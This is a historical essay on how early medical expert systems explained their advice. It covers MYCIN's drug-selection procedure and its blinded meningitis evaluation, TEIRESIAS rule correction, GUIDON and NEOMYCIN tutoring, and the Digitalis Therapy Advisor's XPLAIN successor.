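MYCIN could prompt the physician for clarification when it recognised only part of what they had typed. It had no information about beer, but if a physician typed that the patient drank six cans of beer every morning, the word "drink" was enough to trigger a question about whether the patient was alcoholic. MYCIN also printed any value it had assumed by default, such as a normal temperature, and the physician could override it.

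BAOBAB never worked well enough for the group to add it to MYCIN. ONCOCIN, their later program for a cancer clinic, avoided the language problem with an on-screen form that physicians could complete in almost any order.

### Making the choice of drugs explainable

At first, physicians could question MYCIN's diagnosis but not its treatment. The part of the program that chose the drugs was ordinary LISP code, so the explanation facility had no rules to find and translate. Clancey recalls in *Details of the Revised Therapy Algorithm* that its programmers had patched this code for one special case after another until they were losing track of what any change would do, so they decided to start again.

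The program had to find the best drug for each likely organism while giving as few drugs as possible. These aims often conflict. Four organisms may each have a different best drug, but a patient should usually get no more than two, because of interactions, side effects and cost. The group could not put the whole procedure into rules, since it involved repeatedly building and checking combinations. Clancey's solution used rules for the medical judgments and a simple procedure to apply them:

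1. *Rank the drugs.* For each organism, rules sort the possible drugs into first, second and third choices. One rule makes a drug a third choice if the organism appears resistant to it.
2. *Propose a combination.* The program works down a fixed list of patterns. It looks for one first-choice drug, then two first-choice drugs, then one first choice and one second, then one first choice and one third, and so on.
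3. *Test it.* The combination must cover all the most likely organisms and must not include two drugs of the same class. It must also suit the patient's age and allergies, and any pregnancy. The first combination to pass becomes the advice.

As MYCIN ran, it recorded the reasons for and against each drug, and a separate routine printed them in a sensible order when the physician asked. In one meningitis case, the physician asks why MYCIN recommended chloramphenicol for *E. coli*. The routine prints four reasons: chloramphenicol is a treatment of choice, the organism is sensitive to it, nothing about the patient rules it out, and it is part of the combination that covers every organism with the fewest drugs.

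When a physician asked why MYCIN had not chosen a particular drug, the answer showed where in the selection process the drug was eliminated. In one example, penicillin was a treatment of choice for the patient's *Staphylococcus*, but it was rejected because it was "not definite" that the organism was sensitive to penicillin and there were better candidates.

Clancey lists several gaps in MYCIN's explanations. The program could not interpret the short questions physicians tended to type, such as "Why ampicillin?", or explain why a particular criterion had not applied. The medical justification for the criteria and the initial rankings was available only as notes people had written by hand, with references and comments.

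### Asking for a different regimen

A physician who disliked the recommendation could ask for the next best one and name drugs to exclude. In the same meningitis case, the program first recommended chloramphenicol and gentamicin. When the physician excluded chloramphenicol, the program ran the procedure again and offered gentamicin and methicillin, which it described as "substantially inferior".

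The physician can ask for the details behind this verdict. The original regimen has one first-choice and one second-choice drug, which is the third pattern on the list. The alternative has one first-choice and one third-choice drug, which is the fourth.

Physicians could also enter their own regimen, which was quicker than going through the program's alternatives until the right one appeared. In one example, the physician proposes ampicillin with gentamicin for *E. coli*, and gentamicin alone for *Staphylococcus* and *Klebsiella*, but enters nothing for *Pseudomonas*. The program finds no contraindications. It reports that gentamicin will also cover *Pseudomonas* and changes the entry accordingly. Then it prints the two regimens side by side, with the rank of each drug for each organism.

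The program gives each drug the lowest rank it has for any of the most likely organisms. Gentamicin is a second choice for the *Staphylococcus* but only a third choice for *Klebsiella* when given alone, so the physician's regimen also fits the fourth pattern and ranks below MYCIN's. The physician can see that the disagreement is about how to treat *Klebsiella*, which is much more useful than being told only that MYCIN's regimen is better.

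The program uses gentler wording for the physician's regimen, though, describing it as "not as good as" its own, even though this regimen has the same pattern as the one it described as substantially inferior. Clancey explains in a note that it seemed best to phrase these comparisons as positively as possible, to avoid irritating the user. But a physician who read only the verdict could think the two regimens differed in quality.

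The comparison also used only MYCIN's criteria to evaluate the physician's plan. A physician who thought the program had ranked gentamicin wrongly, or put too much weight on using few drugs, could not change the ranking or the weight to see how the comparison would differ. Clancey expected physicians who disagreed with the criteria to "feel free to reject the results". The program stored the physician's regimen for use in later questions, and the physician decided what to prescribe.

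### TEIRESIAS: correcting the rules

If an error came from MYCIN's rules, a physician could protect one patient by rejecting the advice, but the program would make the same mistake with the next. Fixing the error required changing the knowledge base. Randall Davis built TEIRESIAS so that a medical expert could do this without a programmer. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) includes a complete session.

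MYCIN has concluded that a patient's organism may be *E. coli* or *Pseudomonas*. The expert replies that *Pseudomonas* is wrong and that *Klebsiella* and a species of *Proteus* are missing. TEIRESIAS offers to let the expert look for the fault alone, to guide the search, or to leave the problem for later. The expert chooses guidance. *Knowledge Acquisition I* (1980), a draft book chapter, refers to an earlier version of the example in which the expert uses the explanation facilities to find the fault alone.

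Starting with the wrong answer, TEIRESIAS displays Rule 184, which gives weak support to *Pseudomonas* if the organism is a gram-negative rod, can grow with or without oxygen, and its category is unknown. The expert says the rule is correct but should not have applied, because the program should have determined that the category was Enterobacteriaceae.

TEIRESIAS then displays two rules that could have reached that conclusion and marks the condition that made each one fail. The expert says that both rules are correct and should have failed here. The knowledge base must therefore lack a rule, and TEIRESIAS prompts the expert for one that would identify the category in this case.

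The expert types a rule in English: if the infection is primary bacteremia (a bloodstream infection with no other known source) and the culture came from a normally sterile site, then the organism is Enterobacteriaceae, with a certainty of 0.8. TEIRESIAS misinterprets the two conditions as four, including one that the patient caught the infection in hospital. It translates its version back into English, and the expert sees the mistake and corrects it with a few editing commands.

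Next, TEIRESIAS compares the new rule with similar ones. Rules about category that include the infection and the culture site usually also include where the organism entered the body, so TEIRESIAS suggests adding that condition. The expert agrees, and the program fills in the gastrointestinal tract from this patient's record. It also suggests a second conclusion, which the expert declines. It then prompts the expert for the reason for adding the rule and records it with the expert's name, the date and the case. When TEIRESIAS reruns the consultation with the saved answers, *Pseudomonas* is gone and the two missing bacteria appear.

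The demonstration is impressive, but the case was easy. Davis had created the fault by deleting a single rule, and the user, whom TEIRESIAS addresses as "Dr. Davis", presumably knew what was missing. Davis acknowledges that one rule will not always repair three errors, and that the method suits the later stages of building a knowledge base, when only a few rules are missing or wrong.

TEIRESIAS's suggestions could also mislead, because they were based on the assumption that new rules would resemble old ones. If the existing rules were a poor guide, the program could "continue stubbornly down the wrong path". The condition about the gastrointestinal tract ensured that the new rule would work for this patient, but Davis acknowledges that the right condition might have been more general. Rerunning one case could not show how the rule would affect others, but the group kept a library of cases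 that MYCIN had handled well so that they could check the effect of changes.

TEIRESIAS shows how useful a trace explanation can be to an expert who knows the medicine and has the authority to change the rules. At each step, the expert could say whether a rule was right and supply a correction. Ordinary physicians could use WHY and HOW to follow much of the same reasoning, but the group did not intend them to edit the rules. Van Melle describes physicians using the consultation program and infectious disease experts using a separate program to update the knowledge base.

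It makes sense to separate the power to reject a recommendation from the power to change a rule, because a changed rule would affect every later patient, whereas a rejected recommendation affected only one. But it meant that a physician on the ward who found a bad rule could only reject the advice and tell someone about the problem.

### Testing the advice against specialists

The group's first evaluation of MYCIN's advice on bloodstream infections was encouraging but hard to interpret, because the specialists judging the advice knew it came from a program and often disagreed with one another about the best treatment. When Yu, Fagan and colleagues evaluated its advice on meningitis in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979), they concealed who had written each prescription.

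A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult cases from the records of a county hospital, including at least one each of bacterial, viral, fungal and tuberculous meningitis. The researchers gave the same written case summaries to MYCIN, five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, a fellow in the same field, a resident and a medical student. Adding the treatment each patient had actually received made ten prescriptions per case.

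Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, then rated each prescription as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. The table counts the first two ratings as acceptable. The specialists did not know that one of the prescribers was a computer program.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases accepted by a majority of raters (of 10) | Cases where treatment missed a treatable organism |
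|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five Stanford specialists, range | 34–50 (42.5–62.5%) | 3–5 | 0–1 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN received the highest number of acceptable ratings, but only two more than the best Stanford specialist. The statistical test showed that the ten prescribers were not all equally good (p < 0.01), but not that MYCIN was better than the specialists. With only ten cases, it is safer to conclude that the program's prescriptions were about as good as theirs.

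The experts also disagreed with each other. In one of the three cases where MYCIN's treatment lacked majority support, it had prescribed penicillin for meningococcal meningitis. Four of the eight raters had prescribed the same treatment, and the other four wanted to add chloramphenicol until the laboratory had identified the organism.

The treatment patients actually received also covered every treatable organism, but it often used more drugs than MYCIN recommended. In eight cases the hospital's physicians gave two or three antimicrobials, and in six of those, one or none would have been enough.

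The study tested only prescriptions. The raters saw no explanations, and no physician used MYCIN to treat a patient. Yu and colleagues list the program's ability to justify its advice among the features that might help physicians, but they leave open whether physicians would accept it and whether it would improve care.

### Why MYCIN never reached the wards

The group had intended to test MYCIN on hospital wards. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, they never did, and they stopped work on the infectious disease knowledge base in 1978.

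Some of the reasons the group did not test MYCIN clinically had little to do with users. Axline and Victor Yu, two of the medical experts, were leaving Stanford, and the knowledge base still needed work in other areas of infectious disease. Money to extend an already large and competent program was hard to get. The researchers had also found design weaknesses that they preferred to tackle in a new system. But *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* treats these problems as surmountable, since MYCIN was working and a clinical test would have taken relatively little extra effort. The group decided against a test because they believed physicians would probably not use the program, for "mundane reasons".

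One obstacle to MYCIN's use was that physicians did not feel they needed it. There was good evidence that they often prescribed antibiotics badly, but most seemed satisfied with their own way of choosing them. MYCIN therefore fell short of the group's own 1974 ideal, which was to address a problem with which physicians had asked for help.

MYCIN would also have made extra work for physicians. A physician considering an antibiotic would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to a series of questions, many of them about laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. The group considered linking the machines but lacked the resources. MYCIN also ran on a shared research computer that could not have served clinicians reliably. When that computer was busy, the program paused between questions, and a consultation could have taken 30 minutes or even an hour. Running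 MYCIN on its own machine would have required either too much computing power for the time or a rewrite that the group did not want to take on.

These are the builders' predictions of how physicians would have reacted. They are believable, especially the one about delays, but MYCIN's absence from the wards is not evidence that physicians tried it and rejected it.

MYCIN's knowledge base soon went out of date. Yu and colleagues had credited part of the program's success to frequent updates, but active work on it had ended by the time their article appeared in 1979. Over the next few years, a new generation of cephalosporins, a family of antibiotics, changed the treatment of several common infections. The project no longer had experts correcting the rules, though TEIRESIAS had made this easier to do.

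MYCIN's developers were convinced that physicians rejected purely statistical programs largely because those programs could not explain their advice. They never ran the controlled study in a working clinic that was needed to test whether explanations made physicians more likely to accept a program.

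## GUIDON and NEOMYCIN: why a list of rules is not a reason

MYCIN was never used on the wards, but its rules looked like good teaching material because they came from experts and the explanation facility could already print them in English. William Clancey joined the project in early 1975, and he and Buchanan soon chose a tutoring program as his thesis topic. The program, GUIDON, was running by early 1979. Tutoring was a harder test of MYCIN's explanations than consultation, because students usually lack the experience to fill in what an explanation leaves out.

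GUIDON could discuss almost any case that MYCIN could solve. The student asked for facts about the patient and proposed diagnoses, and GUIDON compared these with what MYCIN's rules supported. About 200 other rules governed the tutoring, for example when to present a summary or ask for a hypothesis. Clancey (1986), in *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons*, explains that he kept the tutoring rules separate from the medical rules so that GUIDON could teach other subjects. It took about an hour to get GUIDON teaching from the rules of SACON, a program that advised engineers on structural analysis.

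GUIDON could infer from a student's guess which evidence the student had in mind. In one example, the student named three possible causes of a patient's meningitis, including *Pseudomonas*. The patient's burns, white blood cell count and hospital-acquired infection all pointed to *Pseudomonas*. But the rules about white cells and hospital infection also pointed to *E. coli* and *Klebsiella*, which the student had left out. GUIDON therefore inferred that the student was thinking of the burns.

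Another dialogue, which Clancey calls pivotal for him, went badly. The student suggests *Neisseria meningitidis* as a cause, and GUIDON prompts for supporting facts. The student gives the patient's age, and GUIDON replies that being 34 is not evidence for *Neisseria*.

Clancey was surprised, because MYCIN had a rule linking ages from 15 to 55 with *Neisseria*. But MYCIN had not yet established the rule's other conditions, so it had drawn no conclusion about the organism. GUIDON therefore treated the patient's age as if it were not evidence, and it would have rejected any other fact the student offered for the same reason.

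Clancey was surprised by how little MYCIN's explanation facility could do for a student. He bases his argument on dialogues like this one and a long study of the rules, not on measurements of what students learned.

### What a rule leaves out

Rule 535, which *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* prints in full, has five conditions. If the infection is meningitis, only circumstantial evidence is available, the meningitis is bacterial, the patient is over 17, and the patient is an alcoholic, then there is evidence for *Diplococcus pneumoniae* (0.3) or *E. coli* (0.2).

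MYCIN treated these as five conditions of the same kind, but only the alcoholism is evidence about the organism. The age condition is there to stop the program from asking whether a child drinks, whereas in the *Neisseria* rule age is the evidence. The form of the rules does not show this difference, so GUIDON could not detect that the student had identified the condition that mattered.

Clancey sorts the missing information into three kinds. One is structural knowledge, which describes how findings and diseases are organised. For example, bacterial meningitis is a kind of meningitis, which is a kind of infection. MYCIN's knowledge base did not record these relations or state anywhere that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

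Strategic knowledge is knowledge of the order in which to pursue questions and hypotheses. In rule 535, meningitis comes before bacterial meningitis because it makes sense to establish the broad category first. The rule's author could express this strategy only by ordering the conditions that way, so WHY could not give the reason for the order.

Sometimes MYCIN had no clinical reason for the order of its questions, because it tried the rules for a goal in the order people had entered them. In one consultation, question 34 asks about alcoholism and question 38 asks whether the patient's spleen has been removed. Both bear on *Diplococcus*, but the three questions between them are about other things. A student who tried to learn from this sequence would be learning an arbitrary order.

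The support knowledge behind Rule 535 is that alcoholics are more likely to inhale secretions from the mouth and throat, where *Diplococcus* normally lives, and that their defences against infection are weaker. Clancey wrote a small program that could print explanations like this for MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules on bacterial meningitis. It related each rule to a standard sequence in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site of infection, multiplies and causes symptoms.

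The rule that a male patient is not pregnant needs very little justification because anyone can see why it is true, and a rule that follows from a definition needs only the definition. Clancey thought rules that depended on a disease process or a drug's effects needed much more justification.

### The tetracycline rule

In April 1975, a few months after joining the project, Clancey wrote an essay asking why one of its simplest rules was hard to understand. The rule was "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." Tetracycline is an antibiotic. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls that he knew what all the words meant but couldn't see why the rule was correct.

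MYCIN could print the rule, report that it had applied it, and trace the patient's age back to what the physician had typed. It could not print the reasoning behind the rule, which Clancey sets out roughly as follows:

1. A young child takes tetracycline.
2. The drug binds to the child's growing bones and teeth, a process called chelation.
3. The permanent teeth become discoloured.
4. Discoloured teeth are an undesirable change to the body.
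5. The physician should therefore not give the drug.

Steps 2 and 3 are about chemistry and its effects, but step 4 is a social judgment that people do not want black teeth. A physician needs to know this to decide whether an exception is safe. If a child has a life-threatening infection and tetracycline is the only drug available, the rule gives the same advice as it would for a mild infection. A physician who knows the reasoning can weigh the risk of stained teeth against the risk of death and decide to prescribe the drug.

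If tetracycline instead caused fatal reactions in young children, the rule could be worded exactly the same, but breaking it could kill a child. A physician who had only the rule could not tell which situation applied.

Clancey gives the age limit as eight in one paper and seven in two others. The reasoning also shows that any such limit is approximate, because the drug does harm by binding to bones and teeth that are still growing. The rule alone does not show whether its number is approximate or exact.

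The rule also depends on structural and strategic knowledge. Age and pregnancy belong to a group of facts about a patient that can make a drug unsuitable. Physicians consider these facts when they choose a treatment, rather than ruling out tetracycline as soon as they hear that the patient is four.

One difficulty is deciding where the explanation should stop. Explaining how chelation works, for example, would soon involve the theory of chemical bonding. Clancey suggests that an explanation is satisfying when it reaches something the listener already understands. Most people know that drugs can have unwanted effects such as nausea, so discoloured teeth are a good place to stop.

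But a satisfying explanation can be false. Medical students had long learned to imagine bacteria eating glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the fluid around the brain and spinal cord is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biological research had discredited this explanation, but Clancey still thought it useful as a memory aid. It would be a poor guide to exceptions, because a physician who breaks a rule relies on the truth of the reason behind it.

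### NEOMYCIN: separating the procedure from the medicine

Clancey's next program concentrated on strategy and structure. He thought these were more limited than support explanations, which he considered a "bottomless pit", so researchers might be able to cover them thoroughly. In 1980 he and Reed Letsinger began working with Tim Beckett, a physician known at Stanford as a good teacher, and taped his interviews and classes.

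In one class, a student asked another student, who was playing a patient with a sore throat, whether gargling helped. Beckett interrupted to suggest first asking a couple of general questions, which might open up other possibilities, "rather than zeroing in." He often gave similar advice, such as not to leave out the important things at the top. Because this advice contained no medical terms, Clancey thought a program could store it separately from the medical facts.

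Clancey and Letsinger's *NEOMYCIN* describes a consultation program that reorganises and extends MYCIN's knowledge in this way. NEOMYCIN's diagnostic procedure consists of meta-rules, which are rules about what to do next. Davis had already written meta-rules for MYCIN, but they contained medical terms. One, for pelvic abscesses, gave rules mentioning Enterobacteriaceae priority over rules mentioning gram-positive rods. The principle behind it is to consider common causes first. Other infections have different common causes, so each would have needed its own meta-rule, and the principle would still not have appeared anywhere.

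NEOMYCIN's meta-rules are general. One, which comes after the meta-rule for common causes, tells the program to pursue any unusual causes of a hypothesis. When the hypothesis is bacterial meningitis, the program looks up its unusual causes in a classification of diseases and finds gram-negative rods, Enterobacteriaceae and *Listeria*. The same meta-rule works for any other disease whose causes the classification divides in this way.

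By 1983 NEOMYCIN had 74 meta-rules, grouped into 30 tasks such as testing a hypothesis or asking general questions. The program could form a hypothesis from early findings, compare it with rival hypotheses and change direction when new information came in. Its knowledge base also included diseases that a physician might confuse with meningitis. MYCIN's exhaustive search was adequate for the few diseases it covered, but Clancey thought such a search unrealistic for medical diagnosis in general.

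### Different answers to WHY and HOW

*Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, 1983) compares the answers of the two programs. In its MYCIN example, the program asks whether a patient, Mary, lives in a crowded environment. When the user asks WHY, the program displays Rule 533, which treats crowded living as weak evidence (0.2) that *Neisseria meningitidis* is causing her meningitis.

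In the NEOMYCIN example, question 17 is whether Mary has been in hospital recently. When the user types WHY, the program answers that it is trying to "round out the diagnostic information" by looking generally into her medical history, and that there are general questions it has not yet asked. The answer does not mention any disease or medical rule.

The user can then ask HOW about the larger task. NEOMYCIN replies that it has formed a general idea of the problem, has confirmed and refined the possible diagnoses through specific questions, and is now filling in the medical history. A student can learn from this that the question about hospitalization is part of a general check, not a test for a suspected hospital-acquired infection.

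In MYCIN, WHY names the rule that needs a fact. In NEOMYCIN, WHY names the task the program is working on and the conditions that triggered the meta-rule for the next step, and HOW lists the actions that the meta-rules for a task have carried out. NEOMYCIN keeps a record of each task and each successful meta-rule, much like MYCIN's history tree. It uses this record to add details of the case to the general wording of its answers.

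Questions 4 and 14, for example, both come from the task of testing a hypothesis. Question 4 is whether Mary has a fever, and the answer to WHY is that the program is trying to decide whether she has an infection, which is strongly associated with fever. Question 14 is about granulomas (small clumps of inflamed tissue), and the answer to WHY is that they would make tuberculosis more likely.

Some of the other answers are poor. When the user asks why the severity of Mary's headache matters, the program answers that severity is "a characterizing feature of headache", which is hardly informative. The answer to a HOW question about tuberculosis lists eight steps, four of which are to thoroughly consider any recent findings. Hasling and colleagues chose to report every task and meta-rule so that programmers could use the explanations for debugging. They planned to work out later how much detail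 each user needed.

NEOMYCIN's answers also lacked support knowledge. The program recorded some causal relations, for example that one condition could be a precursor of tuberculosis, but not the medical models or studies that justified its rules. Like the older program, it could not have explained to a physician why young children should not have tetracycline.

### Who needs the reasons

MYCIN matched specialists in the meningitis evaluation without this extra knowledge, so a program can evidently give good advice without it. Experts often seem to manage without it too. When Clancey asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, they very often could not explain why the rules were correct, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they had consciously taken. He thought this was because the steps from finding to conclusion are usually the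 same for each patient, so physicians don't need to go through them every time. An expert who already knows the tetracycline rule may need only a reminder.

Clancey also did not think it would help to replace the rules with the causal reasoning behind them, because physicians often cannot observe the causal steps directly. They tend to make the diagnosis first and infer from it how the organism entered the body. He concluded that a program should store support knowledge alongside its rules, even though the two would partly overlap.

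The missing reasons matter more to learners and in unusual cases. Clancey describes an outbreak of meningitis caused by the fungus *Coccidioides* in the San Francisco Bay Area. People normally caught the infection by travelling to the San Joaquin Valley, but these patients caught it without going there. Newspapers reported that freak winds had carried the organism to them. A physician who understood how the disease spread could make sense of this, but MYCIN could not have diagnosed these cases with its rules.

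MYCIN was intended for physicians working outside their specialty, who fell somewhere between experts and learners. Many might have known why a common rule was true, but they were less likely to know the reasons behind the rules they most needed advice on.

People who maintain a program need to know the reasons for its rules as well. Converting MYCIN's rules for NEOMYCIN took many hours of consultation with the people who wrote them to find out what the rules and their conditions were for.

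There is much less evidence that strategic explanations helped anyone. Hasling and colleagues mention trials but give no numbers. They report only that users need to understand the medical concepts before they can appreciate an explanation of strategy, which suggests these explanations would be of limited use to beginners.

Clancey's own experience was a little more encouraging. When Beckett presented cases to him, Clancey often lacked the medical knowledge to solve them, but knowing the diagnostic procedure let him ask reasonable questions. For instance, he knew to consider the serious causes of a disease and the common ones, though he still needed someone to tell him what they were.

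Clancey and his colleagues also analysed the reasoning of Beckett's best student and found that it followed the procedure Beckett taught in class. Clancey calls this "an existence proof" and accepts that Beckett's approach might not suit every student. The evidence also comes from one strong student taught by a gifted teacher, and a student who read NEOMYCIN's printed answers might have learned much less.

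### Clancey's later doubts

Looking back in 1993, Clancey still thought the distinction between strategy, structure and support was valid. He regretted calling strategic knowledge "domain-independent", which he now considered misleading, and preferred "domain-general".

Clancey's larger doubt was whether stored rules were what an expert knows. The project had assumed that experts had knowledge in their heads, that the knowledge base was an inventory of it, and that users lacked it. Clancey compares the programmers to priests who receive the word from above and pass it down as commandments. He had come to think that the rules were a model of medical practice, built by people and necessarily incomplete. Students needed to learn how the model related to actual practice, including where its categories came from, when they were misleading, and how physicians settled disagreements about them.

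This changed his view of justification. He had originally thought support knowledge was an objective record of why a rule was correct. By 1993 he believed that people could give any number of arguments for or against a rule as circumstances changed, and that a useful justification would record what had been wrong with the rule's previous version, given how people had used it. The tetracycline rule supports this view only in part. How much stained teeth should count against the drug depends on how ill the child is and what other drugs are available, but the drug stains teeth whatever the circumstances.

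Clancey also says that if he had held these views in 1975, he would have given MYCIN itself to medical students before building GUIDON. He would have included cases that showed what MYCIN could do, then challenged the students to defeat it by finding new cases in the clinic and explaining why it failed.

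## The Digitalis Therapy Advisor and XPLAIN: justifying the rules themselves

While Clancey was discovering at Stanford what MYCIN's rules left out, William Swartout, a graduate student at MIT, found much the same problem in a program that didn't use MYCIN's kind of rules. The program gave advice on digitalis, a group of heart drugs originally derived from foxglove.

Digitalis strengthens a failing heart and steadies some kinds of irregular heartbeat. Around 1980 it was one of the most commonly used drugs in the United States. Its effective dose is close to its toxic dose, the signs of poisoning are subtle, and some patients are much more sensitive to it than others.

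The Digitalis Therapy Advisor was developed at MIT by Howard Silverman, Stephen Pauker and Gorry, whose 1973 paper had made an early case for explanation. Silverman described the program in his thesis, *A Digitalis Therapy Advisor* (1974). Earlier programs had also calculated digitalis doses, but this one lowered the dose in advance for patients with conditions that increase sensitivity to the drug. After the patient had taken some of the drug, the physician reported its good and bad effects, which the program used to adjust the next dose.

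The program's dosing advice did well in a small trial. *Capturing clinical expertise* (Gorry, Silverman and Pauker, 1978) reports that the program "followed" a series of patients on a cardiology service while clinicians managed their treatment. Every patient who developed toxicity had received more digitalis than the program would have recommended. That is encouraging, but some patients who came to no harm may also have received more than that. The trial did not test the program's explanations.

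### Turning code into English

The advisor was procedural code, a set of instructions that the computer carried out in order, and did not use backward chaining. Its developers wrote it in OWL, an English-based programming language that MIT was developing. Many of its steps served as rules, such as reducing the dose if the patient's blood calcium was high.

Swartout (1977), in *A Digitalis Therapy Advisor with Explanations*, added a facility that translated this code into English. It could describe a method in general or use a record of the session to describe what the program had done for a particular patient. For the translation to make sense, the programmer had to organise the code so that each procedure matched an idea physicians already had.

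The facility also let physicians change an earlier answer. Many programs of the time then recalculated everything that came after that answer. Swartout's version recalculated only the affected results and printed a short account of the change's effects.

The program's description of how it checks calcium shows the limits of direct translation. If the calcium level is above 10, or the patient is receiving calcium into a vein, the program sets the "factor of reduction due to hypercalcemia" (high blood calcium) to 0.75 and adds hypercalcemia to the "reasons of reduction". Otherwise it sets the factor to 1.00 and removes hypercalcemia from the reasons. This description is accurate, but readers have to infer that the program will lower the dose, and they don't learn why calcium matters.

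Other answers mostly described the program's record-keeping. When a physician reported that a patient had myxedema, a disease caused by an underactive thyroid, the program took four steps, three of which changed its internal lists. The program needed those three steps to report later why it had reduced the dose, but because they were in the code, the physician had to read about them too.

WHY was no more helpful. If a physician asked why the program requested the calcium level, it answered that its top goal was to begin therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking sensitivity due to calcium.

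### The reasons that stayed with the programmer

In the spring of 1979, Swartout had medical students and fellows run the advisor and ask questions aloud, which he answered himself. He taped and transcribed these sessions but did no formal analysis (Swartout 1983, *XPLAIN*). The transcripts therefore show what kinds of questions people asked, but not how common each kind was.

One user asked how the program calculated its target for the amount of digitalis in the body, which was lower than the user had expected. The existing explanation facility could answer this question. Another user asked why the program recommended reducing the dose temporarily. Swartout explained that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis, but the program could not have given this answer itself. A third user was unsure whether "stable" kidney function included function that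 was abnormal but not changing. Neither the old program nor its successor could clear up this kind of confusion.

The second question led Swartout to conclude that programmers need medical reasons to decide what a program should do, but write down only the resulting instructions because the program can run without the reasons. In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, Swartout (1981) compares this to baking a cake from a recipe without knowing why it includes baking powder. Translating the code into better English would not supply the reasons, because the code does not contain them.

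One remedy is to write the reasons in English, as "canned text" that the program prints when someone asks. Swartout's 1977 facility already used some. In one session, the program asks whether the rhythm of the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, has become regular, and the user types WHY. The first part of the answer comes from the code. The rest is text that Swartout had stored with the question, explaining that this change may suggest digitalis toxicity in a patient with atrial fibrillation. So the old advisor could justify only the questions for which somebody had already written a justification.

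Swartout describes three weaknesses of prewritten explanations. Programmers must anticipate every question, which is nearly impossible for a large system. The computer has no representation of what the text means, so it can't draw an analogy with an earlier answer or give the same explanation in less detail. People can also change the code without updating the text, which can make an explanation false.

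The third problem seems the most serious for a physician, because nothing on the screen would reveal it. The old advisor treated calcium above 10 as high, and a later version raised the threshold to 11. A stored sentence that still gave the threshold as 10 would then have been wrong.

### How XPLAIN wrote an advisor

Swartout's solution was XPLAIN, a system that writes the advisor and records how it does so. It works from two separate bodies of knowledge, which he compares to the two halves of medical school.

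The first is the *domain model*, which contains the sort of facts students learn in class. For example, too much digitalis, low blood potassium and high blood calcium each increase the heart's automaticity, the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its normal pacemaker. Increased automaticity can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heartbeat. The model records these causes and effects but not what to do about them.

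The second consists of *domain principles*, the sort of methods students learn by watching experienced physicians. The principle for anticipating toxicity has three parts:

- *Goal:* anticipate the toxicity of a drug.
- *Domain rationale:* look for a finding that causes a dangerous change which too much of the drug also causes.
- *Prototype method:* if the finding is present, reduce the dose. If not, maintain it.

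This principle does not mention digitalis, calcium or potassium. The automatic programmer, which Swartout calls the Writer, gets these from the domain model:

1. It starts with the goal "administer digitalis" and divides it into smaller goals, one of which is to anticipate toxicity.
2. For each goal, it finds a principle that could achieve it. If several fit, it uses the most specific.
3. It searches the domain model for everything that matches the principle's rationale. Here it finds high calcium, low potassium and cardiomyopathy (damage to the heart muscle).
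4. It fills in the method once for each match. One result is to reduce the dose of digitalis if calcium is high, and otherwise maintain it.
5. It works out how to combine these pieces, then repeats the process on the remaining goals until it reaches basic operations such as multiplication.

The Writer saves the whole tree of goals, along with the principles and facts it used, in a record Swartout calls the refinement structure. The Writer finishes this work before any physician uses the advisor, and the program it produces stays fixed during a consultation.

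In step 5, the Writer has to decide whether the program should reduce the dose once or twice for a patient with both high calcium and low potassium. It checks the domain model to make sure that neither finding causes the other, because if one did, two reductions would count the same problem twice. It also checks that the two together are at least as dangerous as the sum of their separate effects. Both conditions hold, so the advisor makes both reductions.

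The program reduces the dose by multiplying, since repeated subtraction could eventually give a negative dose. In one published example, a patient's calcium is 13, above the threshold of 11, so the program multiplies a dose of 0.25 by 0.8 to get 0.20. If low potassium also called for a factor of 0.8, a patient with both problems would get 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.16.

### The new answer to the old question

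In a sample session with the new program, the user first asks why it needs the patient's potassium level. The program replies that it is anticipating digitalis toxicity. It explains that low potassium and too much digitalis both increase automaticity, which may lead to ventricular fibrillation, so it reduces the dose if potassium is low.

The user then asks the same question about calcium. This answer is shorter because the program keeps track of what it has already explained. The program tells the user that high calcium also increases automaticity and that it will reduce the dose, "as with decreased serum potassium".

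Each part of the first answer comes from a different part of the refinement record. The opening sentence comes from the goal one level up. The next two sentences come from the domain rationale, with its general terms replaced by what they matched in the domain model. The last sentence comes from the prototype method, filled in for potassium.

The justification therefore contains the same facts the Writer used to produce the code. If someone corrects a fact in the model and runs the Writer again, the code and the explanation change together. This avoids the main danger of prewritten text, provided nobody edits the finished code by hand.

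XPLAIN could also give a better overview. The old program described its method for checking sensitivities as seven steps, including "check sensitivity due to calcium" and "check sensitivity due to potassium", without explaining what they had in common. XPLAIN can describe the principle, which is that the program looks for findings that cause a dangerous change also caused by too much digitalis, and reduces the dose if it finds one. It then lists the three findings. A physician could notice from this description that a fourth finding belongs on the list, which would be much harder from the seven steps.

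But the answers contained medical reasons only where the principle behind a step had a domain rationale. In another exchange, the program asks about an abnormal rhythm, and when the user asks WHY, it answers that too much digitalis may cause it. When the user asks WHY again, the program answers only that it is assessing digitalis toxicity and that looking for highly specific signs is one step in that assessment. This second answer is much like the old program's answer about calcium.

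### Why this much less?

XPLAIN could explain why high calcium was a reason to reduce the digitalis dose, but not why the reduction should be 20%. The causal links in the domain model included no numbers, so the Writer prompted the system's developer for any it needed. A physician who asked how the program had reduced the dose would see the formula and the factor of 0.8, but no reason for choosing 0.8 over the old program's 0.75.

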